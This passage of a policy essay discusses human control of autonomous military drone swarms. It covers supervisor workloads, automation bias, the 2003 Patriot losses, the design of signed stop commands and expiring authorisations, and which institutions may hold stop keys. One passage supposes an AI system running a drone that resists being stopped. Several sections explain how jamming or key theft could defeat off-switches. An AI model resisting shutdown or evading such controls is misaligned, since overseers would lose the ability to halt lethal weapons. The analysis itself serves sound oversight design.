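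In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, opened a $100 million prize contest for such a system, which it calls an orchestrator. The software should turn a commander's plain-language goal into instructions for many vehicles. A goal such as "Hold the crossing until morning" gives no area, number of attacks or exact time, so the software has to supply them. The commander should have to approve the resulting numbers, as in the sample authorisation, and not only the sentence.

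*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV, says the department announced a second effort in June. The department's chief AI officer described it as "an interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management and targeting, and promised that human judgment would stay "at the center of every targeting decision". The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may decide how many people are available to exercise that judgment. Vincent reports that the memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields and 7 January for nominating the commander.

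Ukraine has used small drone swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, one scouting and two carrying bombs. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. A person still decided whether to use force. The operation took three people instead of the nine it would otherwise have needed.

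Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is not fully autonomous just because it chooses when to fire. The Ukrainian swarm is semi-autonomous if the soldiers picked out a particular trench, but less clearly so if they marked a zone and the drones found the trench themselves. A swarm of three drones is also weak evidence about a swarm of 1,000, because one person can still watch three video feeds.

### How many supervisors 1,000 drones need

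Suppose 1,000 drones each propose one attack every ten minutes, and a person must approve each attack. That makes 100 proposals a minute. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each can handle two a minute, so the army needs 50 supervisors working without breaks. At five seconds each, a supervisor can handle 12 a minute, so nine are enough.

Nine people would then have to be busy 93 per cent of the time, each ruling on about 670 proposals an hour. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, each supervisor has to find about seven bad ones among more than 660 good ones every hour. Nobody can keep that up for a shift, so the job would need at least 18 people.

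Proposals also arrive in bursts. If an enemy column appears and 300 drones propose attacks in the same minute, nine supervisors need nearly three minutes to review them all. By then a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has moved more than two kilometres, and the supervisor is deciding about a road that may now have other traffic on it.

If each approval took 30 seconds, the ten million drones in Amodei's warning would need 500,000 supervisors, twice the number of platoon commanders in a human army of that size. At five seconds each, they would need about 83,000, so faster approval also reduces the number of people who could refuse.

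Real campaigns have not yet reached these rates. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war with Iran and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace. The article argues that people cannot verify that many targets in a day. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 14 reviewers on duty at all times could spend 20 minutes on each. Staffing and commanders' willingness to wait limit the checking more than the number of targets does. The article also relays a 972 Magazine report that Israeli officers spent only a few seconds approving targets that an AI system called Lavender had generated in Gaza.

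### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says supervisors also need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

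Requiring human approval by default would be only a small military disadvantage in many cases. If approval took five seconds, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would move about 70 metres, and a drone that had already circled for half an hour could follow it that far. A commander who wanted to remove the requirement would also have to give a reason.

But the rule only sets how long a proposal must wait. It should also set how long a person must look at it. With 100 proposals a minute and a wait of five seconds, about eight proposals are open at any moment. One supervisor could be responsible for all eight, and every attack would still have had its five-second window. Congress could close this gap by requiring one person to give each proposal five seconds of undivided attention, or by capping the number of proposals per supervisor. It should also specify that an attack is rejected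 if the supervisor doesn't respond. Otherwise a developer could design the weapon to fire when the five seconds run out.

The evidence for choosing five seconds is weak. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to build a minimal picture of a situation, and that the gains diminish after about seven. It cites a 2017 driving experiment by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, who showed 34 people short animated clips of traffic and then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road. Their placement improved with longer clips until about seven to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A supervisor who needs to know whether a vehicle is approaching a checkpoint or driving away would therefore want much longer than five seconds. The experiment also did not test decisions about whether to use lethal force.

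ARI's own account of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, also counts against the five-second figure. ARI argues there that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. By that reasoning, a five-second approval would also be meaningless unless the supervisor had already been watching the target for some time.

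The waiver is another weak point. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an answer, so commanders would need waivers wherever the enemy jams signals, which could be most of the front in a major war. The mission limits would then be the only control left, and the proposal does not specify them.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile as the aircraft returned to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

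The British board of inquiry, whose report appeared in 2004, found several contributory causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were very general, covering types used worldwide and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado probably had a fault in the equipment that identifies it as friendly. The battery lacked its normal communications, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

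ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, whereas the British board said the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the board is right, a five-second rule would not have saved the aircraft, because the crew already had several times that long. They needed a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

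After the Tornado, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person acted. ARI, drawing on the work of the Army researcher John Hawley, describes how this safeguard failed. When the system reported an incoming missile, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

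In a January 2005 report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It explained that rare errors mattered because, with some 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot units, the radars had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. A commander planning for 1,000 drones faces the same problem, because using so many weapons multiplies the chances for a rare error to occur.

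### Do supervisors notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested for this bias in more than 500 people. Participants watched a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it from memory, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire.

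The robot's opinion was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. They were not soldiers and the task was deliberately hard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained operators. But a blurred night image from a drone is also hard to read, and the five-second supervisor would see one every few seconds.

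In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most vulnerable to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a two-day course might lead sceptical supervisors to trust the system too much. The new robotics careers would need to include enough training to get people past that stage.

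An army could test its own supervisors by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals into exercises, such as a bus labelled as a troop carrier, and counting how many they reject. If they approve 19 out of 20 buses with five seconds to review each one, but only five out of 20 with 30 seconds, the army needs the 50 supervisors.

### A decision for each attack, or limits set beforehand

Those who want a person to decide on every attack first point out that circumstances can change after launch. Soldiers may surrender or a delayed ferry may dock, and an authorisation signed an hour earlier does not reflect either change. Responsible Statecraft adds that the laws of war assume a person who can explain why a particular target was lawful. A commander who approved only an area and a time can explain those, but may have known nothing about the vehicle the drone chose. ARI also quotes Scharre's earlier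 judgment that, for many applications, a person could keep authorising targets without much delay.

Those who think limits are enough reply that a commander with an hour to plan, a map and a lawyer can judge better than a tired supervisor with five seconds. The Patriot losses and the bias experiments support what they say about the supervisor. But the Patriot's general criteria for recognising missiles were also a limit set in advance by people with plenty of time, and they were too broad, so planning ahead does not help if the planners expect the wrong situation.

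American policy is closer to the second view. In 2021 an Army colonel stated that a human had to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong", and the 2023 directive did not add such a requirement. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further. According to NDTV, it foresees systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, and it warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official nevertheless told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true only if some attacks do not count as critical decisions, or if the official was not talking about the future systems that the doctrine describes.

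*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), by a US Army colonel, takes a middle position. It proposes controls that become stricter as autonomy increases, and would let a weapon that has lost contact act only under strict conditions programmed in advance. Bell also gives a reason to doubt that such conditions would last. Before the First World War, naval rules required warships to stop merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews before sinking them. Germany abandoned this for its submarines in 1915. The United States supported restoring the rules between the wars, then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. An army that is losing will probably also widen the areas where its drones may operate and lengthen their missions.

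A mission authorisation also needs only one signature, whereas approving each attack requires many supervisors, who could refuse an unlawful order. If the target were the parliament building, they would recognise it in less than 30 seconds. A president could probably find nine loyal supervisors, but would have more trouble finding 50 for every 1,000 drones in a large force.

An army could divide its missions as the panel did for the town drone, with a supervisor deciding on each attack near civilians and tight limits in areas without them. A supervisor should also decide on each attack on people. Where these decisions are required, the army should launch only as many drones as its supervisors can handle. A force that may have to fight in both kinds of area needs both controls, and switching between them should require a commander's order, so that drones don't switch automatically when they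 lose their signal.

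## Building an off-switch that works in war

The commander who sent 30 drones across the river at night set a timer to end their attacks at 02:40. Suppose that at 02:10 a patrol reports families fleeing along the north bank, or a court suspends the operation. The commander foresaw neither when setting the limits, so somebody has to stop the drones early, either by sending a stop command or by withholding permission to continue. The timer ends the attacks if this off-switch fails, but it can't replace the off-switch because nobody can shorten it once the drones have left.

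Engineers can choose from five main designs, and a careful army would combine several of them:

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail | The weapon after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A working radio link when the order comes | Jamming, a broken receiver or transmitter | Active |
| Expiring authorisation | A link often enough for renewals, and a good clock | Jamming of renewals; a slow clock | Inactive without renewals; active too long with a slow clock |
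| Built-in timer or boundary | A clock or a position, but no radio link | A wrong clock or position; limits that are too wide | Usually active |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | A charge, switch or battery that ends the weapon's working life | A dud mechanism; an explosion in the wrong place | Active, or inert with a live warhead |
| Halt at the coordinating system | Drones that cannot attack without its tasks | Drones out of contact | Inactive, or active if the drones can carry on alone |

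What the weapon does after a failure matters at least as much as how often failures happen, because in war an enemy will try to cause them.

### A stop command by radio

With a stop command, an overseer presses a button, a transmitter broadcasts a short message, and every drone that receives it breaks off its attack. The drawback is that a drone will keep attacking if the message doesn't reach it, either because it is behind a hill or because it has no antenna, as was reportedly the case with one recovered drone.

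Launch sites use the same idea to destroy rockets that stray towards towns. The American rule, in the online federal code eCFR, requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence for both the part of the system on the rocket and any part on the ground. Each part may therefore fail about once in 1,000 uses, and a system that needs both may fail about twice in 1,000. An older version of the rule, reproduced by the regulations website CustomsMobile, counted the power supply and air conditioning as part of the command system, along with switches, software, transmitters and antennas.

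To prove a reliability of 0.999 by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Launch companies can't blow up 3,000 rockets, so they also rely on analysis and component tests. A stop command leaves the drone intact, so an army could run 3,000 trials.

The Federal Aviation Administration's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) would accept a lower reliability of 0.9 for rockets whose foreseeable failures would cause at most 0.01 casualties on average. Twenty-nine flawless trials could show that reliability. An armed drone that ignores a stop command could easily do more harm, so it belongs under the stricter standard.

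The draft also counts a safety system as reliable only if it destroys the rocket when required and leaves a normal flight alone. If the system cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act, analysts must treat its reliability as zero. By that rule, a stop command that cannot get through jamming would be rated at zero for wartime use, even if it had worked well on a test range without jamming.

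An off-switch can also fail by acting too late, as happened with SpaceX's Starship on 20 April 2023. The rocket left its planned path and its onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", as the FAA (2023) wrote to the company. BusinessLIVE's *SpaceX Starship probe in US ends with 63 regulatory fixes* (2023) gives Elon Musk's estimate that the command came about 40 seconds late, while Fortune (2023) reports that the system took nearly a minute to blow up the rocket. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. Testers should therefore measure the time until the weapon stops, not just until it acknowledges the order.

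These standards mostly concern accidents. A history of nuclear weapon locks on a Columbia University website distinguishes safety mechanisms, which prevent accidents, from security systems, which must resist a determined adversary. Rocket operators must manage radio interference, but they don't normally face an opposing army trying to block the destruct command.

An army can make a stop command harder to block by repeating it and sending it over several frequencies, relays and satellites. A stop command with proof of its origin takes only roughly 100 bytes, whereas live video takes hundreds of thousands of bytes a second, so the command may get through on a link too poor to show a supervisor any video.

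### Proving that a command is genuine

An enemy who could forge the commander's messages could halt the drones with a fake stop command, or use a fake permission to keep them attacking after their own army had tried to stop them. Each drone therefore has to check who sent a command and whether anyone has altered it.

Digital signatures let a drone check that a message came from its overseer and has not been changed. The overseer's computer creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that goes into every drone. To sign a message, the computer combines it with the private key to produce a signature, a string of digits that fits only that message. The drone uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If anyone changes "stop" to "continue", or moves a boundary by a metre, the check fails. Someone who has only the public key can check signatures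 but cannot make them, because no publicly known method lets today's computers work out the private key from the public one in any useful time.

The enemy will capture drones. If every drone held the same secret password, the enemy could take it from one intact wreck and command all the others. A drone that holds only a public key contains nothing that would help to forge a command.

A signature doesn't reveal whether a message is new, so an enemy might record a genuine permission on Monday and broadcast it again on Thursday. Each message therefore also needs a serial number and a period of validity. Before obeying, the drone would check that:

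- the signature comes from a key entitled to give this kind of command
- the command is addressed to this drone or its group
- the serial number is higher than that of the last command it accepted
- the period of validity has not ended

Overseers can keep their private keys in tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. The drone's list of public keys needs protection too, because anyone who can replace it can take command of the drone. The drone should accept a new key only if the existing key-holders have signed it.

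Requiring several signatures protects against a single thief or traitor but makes the switch slower. Suppose three people each hold a key and each can be reached 90 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop the drones, the army can reach enough keyholders 99.9 per cent of the time. That drops to about 97 per cent if two must sign and 73 per cent if all three must. An army could require one signature to stop the drones and two to resume, since it can usually undo a mistaken stop but not a mistaken attack.

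A valid digital signature proves only that somebody used the key. It can't show that a general signed freely or had the legal authority to sign, so the choice of key-holders matters as much as the cryptography.

### Permission that runs out

An expiring authorisation lets a drone attack for a set time, say ten minutes, after which it must stop unless a renewal has arrived. Many trains have a similar device, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressing or the brakes come on. An overseer can therefore stop the drones by not renewing their permission, even if the enemy has destroyed the transmitter.

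A related principle has been used in nuclear weapons for decades. The Columbia history describes what American inspectors found at allied airfields in Germany and Turkey around 1960. A foreign pilot sat on the runway in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

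In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. These locks, later called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code from higher headquarters. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) reports a claim that Kennedy's order led the US National Security Agency to invent cryptography with paired public and private keys.

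Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks, in rising order of difficulty:

1. stopping a deranged individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
4. making the weapons useless to anyone who seized them

None of these aims is to restrain the president. The locks strengthen his control over everyone below him. Expiring authorisations for a drone force would do the same if he alone could renew them, and they would not help against a president whose term has ended unless somebody else had to sign the renewals.

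The later locks have features that would suit drones. According to the Columbia history, a single transmission can unlock a group of weapons, and some codes disarm or disable a weapon. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock makes the weapon unusable until the factory reassembles it.

Unlike a nuclear weapon, which needs permission once, a drone that attacks every hour needs it repeatedly. Renewing permission separately for 1,000 drones every ten minutes would take 144,000 messages a day, so an army would probably renew it for groups of drones at once.

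The locks also took much longer to install than planned. Wiesner estimated that the programme Kennedy chose would be finished in August 1964, but according to the Columbia history, the defense secretary learned in 1974 that many tactical weapons still had no locks. The work took another two years.

The Navy's weapons did not have these locks at sea, partly because submarines are hard to reach by radio. Instead, launching a submarine's missiles required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. Drones in a valley where radio signals are jammed are also hard to reach, but they have no crew on board to prevent an unauthorized launch in place of a lock.

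The history also repeats a claim that the Pentagon set the secret unlock code at American missile silos to eight zeros. Whether or not this is true, people are tempted to weaken safeguards that slow them down. A busy headquarters could similarly defeat the purpose of expiring authorisations by signing permissions for 24 hours at a time.

### Ten minutes or an hour

Suppose 1,000 drones each attack once an hour, and an overseer decides to stop them just after their permission to attack is renewed. If no stop command gets through, they make about 167 more attacks before a ten-minute permission expires, or 1,000 before a sixty-minute one does. If the overseer decides at a random moment between renewals, the averages are half that, about 83 and 500.

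A shorter permission reduces the harm but is easier for the enemy to exploit. Suppose headquarters tries to renew each drone's permission once a minute and jamming defeats 90 per cent of the attempts. With ten-minute permissions, each drone has ten chances to receive the next one. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. If drones without permission must fly home, only about 8 per cent of the force will still be fighting after six rounds of renewals, and the enemy will have removed the rest by jamming alone. If they can wait and resume when a later renewal arrives, about 65 per cent will be active at any time.

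Stop commands face the same jamming. If overseers send one every minute and each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching any given drone, the results are:

| Length of permission | Further attacks if no stop command gets through | Further attacks if 10 per cent get through | Chance that a drone misses its renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 | 98 | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 144 | 4% |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 150 | 0.2% |

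If even a tenth of the stop commands get through, cutting the permission from an hour to ten minutes prevents only 52 attacks but grounds a third of the drones in every round. The longer permission therefore looks better against ordinary jamming. A short one is worth grounding those drones when overseers may lose contact altogether, or when the people who control the transmitters refuse to send the stop command. Such a refusal is quite likely in a coup, since the president's own staff would be running the transmitters.

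The 35 per cent figure also holds only if the ten attempts are independent, and often they won't be. A jammer that blocks the first attempt from a nearby hilltop will probably block the other nine. In the worst case, all ten succeed or fail together, and 90 per cent of the drones miss their renewal. An army should therefore measure during exercises how long its drones lose contact.

Limiting the number of attacks as well as the length of permissions eases the trade-off. With 200 single-attack permits, like the six for the river crossing, the force can make at most 200 attacks, even if permissions last an hour and it has no contact. The army could also use ten-minute permissions near towns and hour-long ones over open sea.

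A commander who expects heavy jamming may want to sign a long-lasting permission before the drones leave. Wiesner provided for something similar with nuclear weapons by letting headquarters give the code to the American officer guarding a weapon in the field. He acknowledged that this returned control to the level that existed before the locks. But the officer could still judge whether to use the code, whereas a drone will act on its permission without making that judgment.

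### Timers, boundaries and self-destruction

A timer or boundary inside the weapon works without a command link, so jamming the link does not affect it. States have already agreed on numerical standards for how anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets must shut themselves off. The rules are in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United Nations treaty register lists 106 parties to the protocol.

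Under the protocol, no more than 10 per cent of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently deactivates it, for example by running down its battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but only ten may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the backup must disable 990 of them.

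Two mediocre mechanisms can thus combine to make a good one. Designers of nuclear weapons use the same calculation to prevent accidents. The Columbia history cites an estimate that a single isolating switch, called a strong link, fails in fewer than one in 1,000 fires or crashes, so two independent switches are needed to get below one in a million. The timer and the stop command on a drone would also have to be independent, because one software fault can disable both if they run on the same computer.

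The protocol uses three terms that would mean different things for a drone:

- **Self-destruction** would blow up the drone or its warhead.
- **Self-neutralisation** would make the warhead inoperable, perhaps by locking its fuse, but leave the drone intact.
- **Self-deactivation** would rely on something irreversibly running out, such as a battery that the fuse cannot work without.

An empty flight battery does not make a drone safe, because the drone may fall into a field with its fuse still live, and children may find it.

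The time limits for mines are also much too long for drones. A reusable drone that attacks once an hour could make 720 attacks in 30 days, so its limit should be set in hours. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no failure rates and requires the shut-off mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". States that want drones for destroying tanks would probably ask for the same leniency.

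Government experts borrowed the three terms for autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that preceded the text adopted in September 2026, asked states to ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have one of the three mechanisms. The "or" would allow a weapon that nobody can stop, as long as it eventually destroys itself. The draft also did not define "timely", which should mean a second or two for a drone a few hundred metres from a bus.

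Some boundaries could be permanent. Amodei also wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer could help enforce this by building in a map that stops the drones from attacking inside their own country. This would hinder a president who sends drones against parliament, provided that his staff cannot load a new map. It would also make the drones useless against invaders on home territory, where Ukraine has fought most of its war. Any country that fears invasion will therefore want a way to unlock the map, preferably one that needs a signature from outside the government.

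### Halting the coordinating system

When a single computer assigns every target, overseers can stop many drones with one order to that computer. The order should be to recall the drones and cancel their tasks, because switching the computer off may trigger the drones' fallback mode. If 900 of 1,000 drones are in contact, the recall stops those 900 within seconds. The other 100 will stop only if they cannot attack without a new task or permission. Otherwise they could make another 100 attacks in the next hour.

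Drones in a decentralised group can pass a signed stop command from one to the next. Because the command is signed, a drone that relays it cannot alter it unnoticed. If every drone that has the command passes it to one new drone each second, the number that have it doubles each second and reaches 1,000 in about ten seconds. Hills and jamming will slow the command and may keep it from reaching some drones, so each drone should also carry an authorisation that expires.

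### What a halted drone should do

The stop command should lock the warhead and let the drone keep flying, because a drone that cut its motor would fall, with its explosives, on whatever was below. The safest place for the lock is a separate circuit between the targeting computer and the fuse, where it still works if the main software has crashed or an AI system running the drone resists being stopped. A heavy drone can still kill people by flying into them with its warhead locked, so the command must also make it turn away.

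The drone can then do one of several things, depending on its battery and what is below:

- circle and wait, if the halt may last only a few minutes
- fly home and land, if it has enough charge
- land in an empty place chosen before launch, where the enemy may find it
- destroy itself in the air, but only over empty ground or water

A drone 20 kilometres from home that flies at 60 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to return. If it can fly for only 40 minutes, it cannot get home from that distance once it has been in the air for more than 20. The crew should choose other landing places before launch, because the drone may have no radio link when it has to land.

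Some attacks will be too far advanced to stop. A drone diving at 50 metres per second travels 100 metres in the two seconds it might take to check a stop command. If it needs another 100 metres to pull up, the command must arrive when the drone is at least 200 metres from its target, or four seconds before impact. Turning later may be worse than continuing, since a drone that misses a tank may hit the house behind it. Manufacturers should measure this stopping distance and give it to commanders, so they know that a stop order will not halt an attack in its last few seconds.

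Switching off an autonomous weapon can get people killed. If overseers switch off a warship's missile defences while a missile is 20 seconds away, the crew may die. Drones may also be the only protection for a convoy or a field hospital. A signed order to stop could therefore cover only certain areas, missions or types of target, so that a court could forbid attacks in the capital without switching off the air defences at the border. Where a crew can take over, the halt should return control to them and leave the weapon able to fire.

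Overseers could also give units a few minutes' warning before a shutdown to find cover or prepare other weapons, but the attacks would continue in the meantime. If 1,000 drones each attack once an hour, they will carry out about 83 more attacks during five minutes' notice. That delay may be acceptable when a court suspends an operation over a paperwork defect, but not when the drones are attacking buses.

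Giving the off-switch more options also creates more room for error and abuse. A tired officer may choose the wrong area, and a government could label its drones over parliament "air defence" to exempt them from shutdown. The off-switch should always include a simple command that stops everything except defences against incoming missiles, and someone should check in peacetime which weapons are exempt.

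### An off-switch is also a target

Armies will object that any off-switch gives the enemy something to attack. An enemy that steals a key, bribes its holder or jams the renewals might in one afternoon ground a force that it could not have shot down in months. Good encryption prevents forged commands but not bribery or jamming. As a country comes to depend more on its drones, its enemies will spend more on finding a way to stop them.

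One reply is that any drone that takes orders is already vulnerable to forged ones. An enemy who can forge orders could send the drone against its own army, which is worse than stopping it, and a separate stop command would then be the owner's best defence. This reply is good for stop commands but weaker for expiring authorisations, because an enemy could disable a drone by blocking contact until its authorisation expires, even if it could otherwise have kept fighting.

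Wiesner argued in 1962 that a code procedure should be possible "wherever a go code can be transmitted". A nuclear weapon waiting for a launch order meets that condition. But armies want autonomous drones partly for places where no order can reach them, and his argument does not apply there.

A better reply comes from the history of the nuclear locks. According to the Columbia account, the US military resisted the locks for a long time, then accepted them because they let it spread out its weapons in a crisis, protecting them from a single strike, without losing control of them. Officers might come to accept off-switches for a similar reason. A government that can recall its drones after launch can send them closer to a border, or let them search a wider area, than one that cannot.

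Designers can also limit the damage from a successful attack on the switch. If each group of 100 drones has its own stop key, someone who steals one key can halt only that group, and commanders can replace the key and restart the drones. A short pause usually does less harm than an unlawful attack, but if the drones stop while a tank column is approaching a town, an hour may be enough to lose the town.

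How much a strict off-switch weakens an army depends on where its drones are. At the front, where the enemy jams constantly, permissions that last only ten minutes could disarm much of the force. In the capital, they would do little harm to the army's defenses because there is usually no enemy jammer within range. The capital is also where a president whose term has expired would want to use the drones. An army could therefore require ten-minute permissions at home and allow longer ones at the front, as long as the government cannot switch a drone from home to front-line settings with only its own signature.

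## Deciding who may stop the weapons: commanders, panels, courts and legislatures

In many countries, courts and legislatures have some power to end a military operation, but only the armed forces can make the weapons stop. Drones respond only to the keys stored in them, so a state has to decide who holds one of those keys as well as who may order a halt. Amodei suggested a legal review panel or the judiciary. Field commanders, senior civilians and legislatures are also candidates. In the United States, their positions are roughly these:

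| Holder | Legal power to stop attacks | Time needed | Access to secret facts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field commander | Can halt the unit's own attacks unless a superior orders otherwise | Seconds to minutes | Knows the local situation, but little beyond it | May have given the unlawful order, or may fear whoever did |
| Defense secretary | Can order any unit to stop, subject to the president | Minutes to hours | Sees nearly everything | The president can dismiss the secretary |
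| Independent legal panel | None until a statute grants it | Minutes with a member on duty, otherwise days | Sees what the statute allows | Biased appointments; reliance on the ministry for facts |
| Judge | Can forbid unlawful action if the right person sues | Hours to years | Sees what the parties file, unless the government claims secrecy | Stays by higher courts; false evidence |
| Legislature | Can cut off money or withdraw an authorisation | Weeks to months | A few members get secret briefings | The president's veto; party loyalty |

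### Commanders and defense secretaries

After a drone has hit one bus, only a field commander could act fast enough to save the next, so someone close to the fighting should always be able to stop the drones. The duty to take precautions already obliges attackers to call off such attacks. But the officer watching the footage may not know whether the legislature has authorised the war or a court has suspended it. An officer who halts a superior's operation and is wrong about the law risks a court martial. A statute could protect anyone who stops the drones in good faith, though nervous officers would then stop some lawful attacks too.

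A defense secretary knows much more but depends on the president. In August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military not to act on unusual White House orders without checking with him. He probably lacked the legal power to do this, and Nixon could have dismissed him. A key would let a secretary like Schlesinger halt drones as well as delay officers, but only until the president appointed someone more compliant. A one-week delay before a successor's key became active would help.

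### A legal panel on call

A panel with power over operations would need somebody on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so if members work 40 hours each, filling one seat takes at least five people and filling three takes at least 13. The member on duty could act alone to stop the drones, and three members could then decide within six hours whether to keep them stopped.

The panel should receive the drones' attack records directly, because a ministry that summarizes them can leave out embarrassing attacks. Protecting the panel's independence may be harder. Since 2020 the US Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal, and it might decide that a panel able to halt the army must answer to the president. If the president could dismiss the panel's members, they would offer little protection against that president. Federal judges are better protected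 from dismissal, since they serve for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment.

### Cambodia, 1973

In the summer of 1973, judges and legislators both tried to stop the US bombing of Cambodia, which had continued after US troops left Vietnam. Elizabeth Holtzman, a congresswoman from New York, and several Air Force officers sued Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, arguing that Congress had never authorised the campaign. Meanwhile, Congress was trying to cut off funding for it.

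| Date | What happened | Effect on the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | The House refuses to transfer $175 million to pay for it | None |
| June | Both houses vote to cut off funds at once, and Nixon vetoes the bill | None |
| 1 July | Nixon signs a compromise that cuts off funds from 15 August | None for 45 days |
| 25 July | Judge Orrin Judd forbids the bombing, with effect from 27 July | None |
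| 27 July | An appeals court stays (suspends) Judd's order | Continues |
| 1 August | Justice Thurgood Marshall refuses to lift the stay | Continues |
| 4 August | An order by Justice William Douglas reinstates the ban, and the other eight justices overrule him the same day | Continues |
| 8 August | The appeals court reverses Judd's judgment by two votes to one | Continues |
| 15 August | The funding cut-off takes effect | Ends |

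Marshall and Douglas both doubted the legality of the bombing, but they disagreed about what one justice could do during the court's summer recess. In *Holtzman v. Schlesinger* (Marshall, 1973), Marshall wrote that he might well have found the bombing unconstitutional if the decision had been his alone. But he considered himself a stand-in for the whole court and could not be sure that his colleagues would agree. He also wrote that the justices had little or no information to judge how a halt would affect foreign policy, although the government had supplied no sworn statement that a halt would do serious harm.

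The plaintiffs' lawyer then flew across the country and drove through the night to Yakima, Washington, where Douglas heard the case in the post office. In his *Holtzman v. Schlesinger* opinion, Douglas (1973) compared the case to a death-penalty appeal. Judges postpone an execution when they doubt whether the prisoner has had a lawful trial, because death is irrevocable. Here, too, someone was about to die, either a Cambodian farmer or an American pilot, so he restored the ban while the courts considered the case.

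Justice Douglas's opinion came out at 9.30 a.m. on 4 August. Before 3 p.m. he learned by telephone that the other eight justices disagreed with him. His dissent in *Schlesinger v. Holtzman* (Marshall, 1973) objected that the court needs six justices present to act, and that colleagues scattered around the country could not have studied his opinion in that time. An off-switch controlled by judges would need rules for such an emergency, including how many judges must take part, whether they may vote by telephone, and whether the weapons stay off while they decide.

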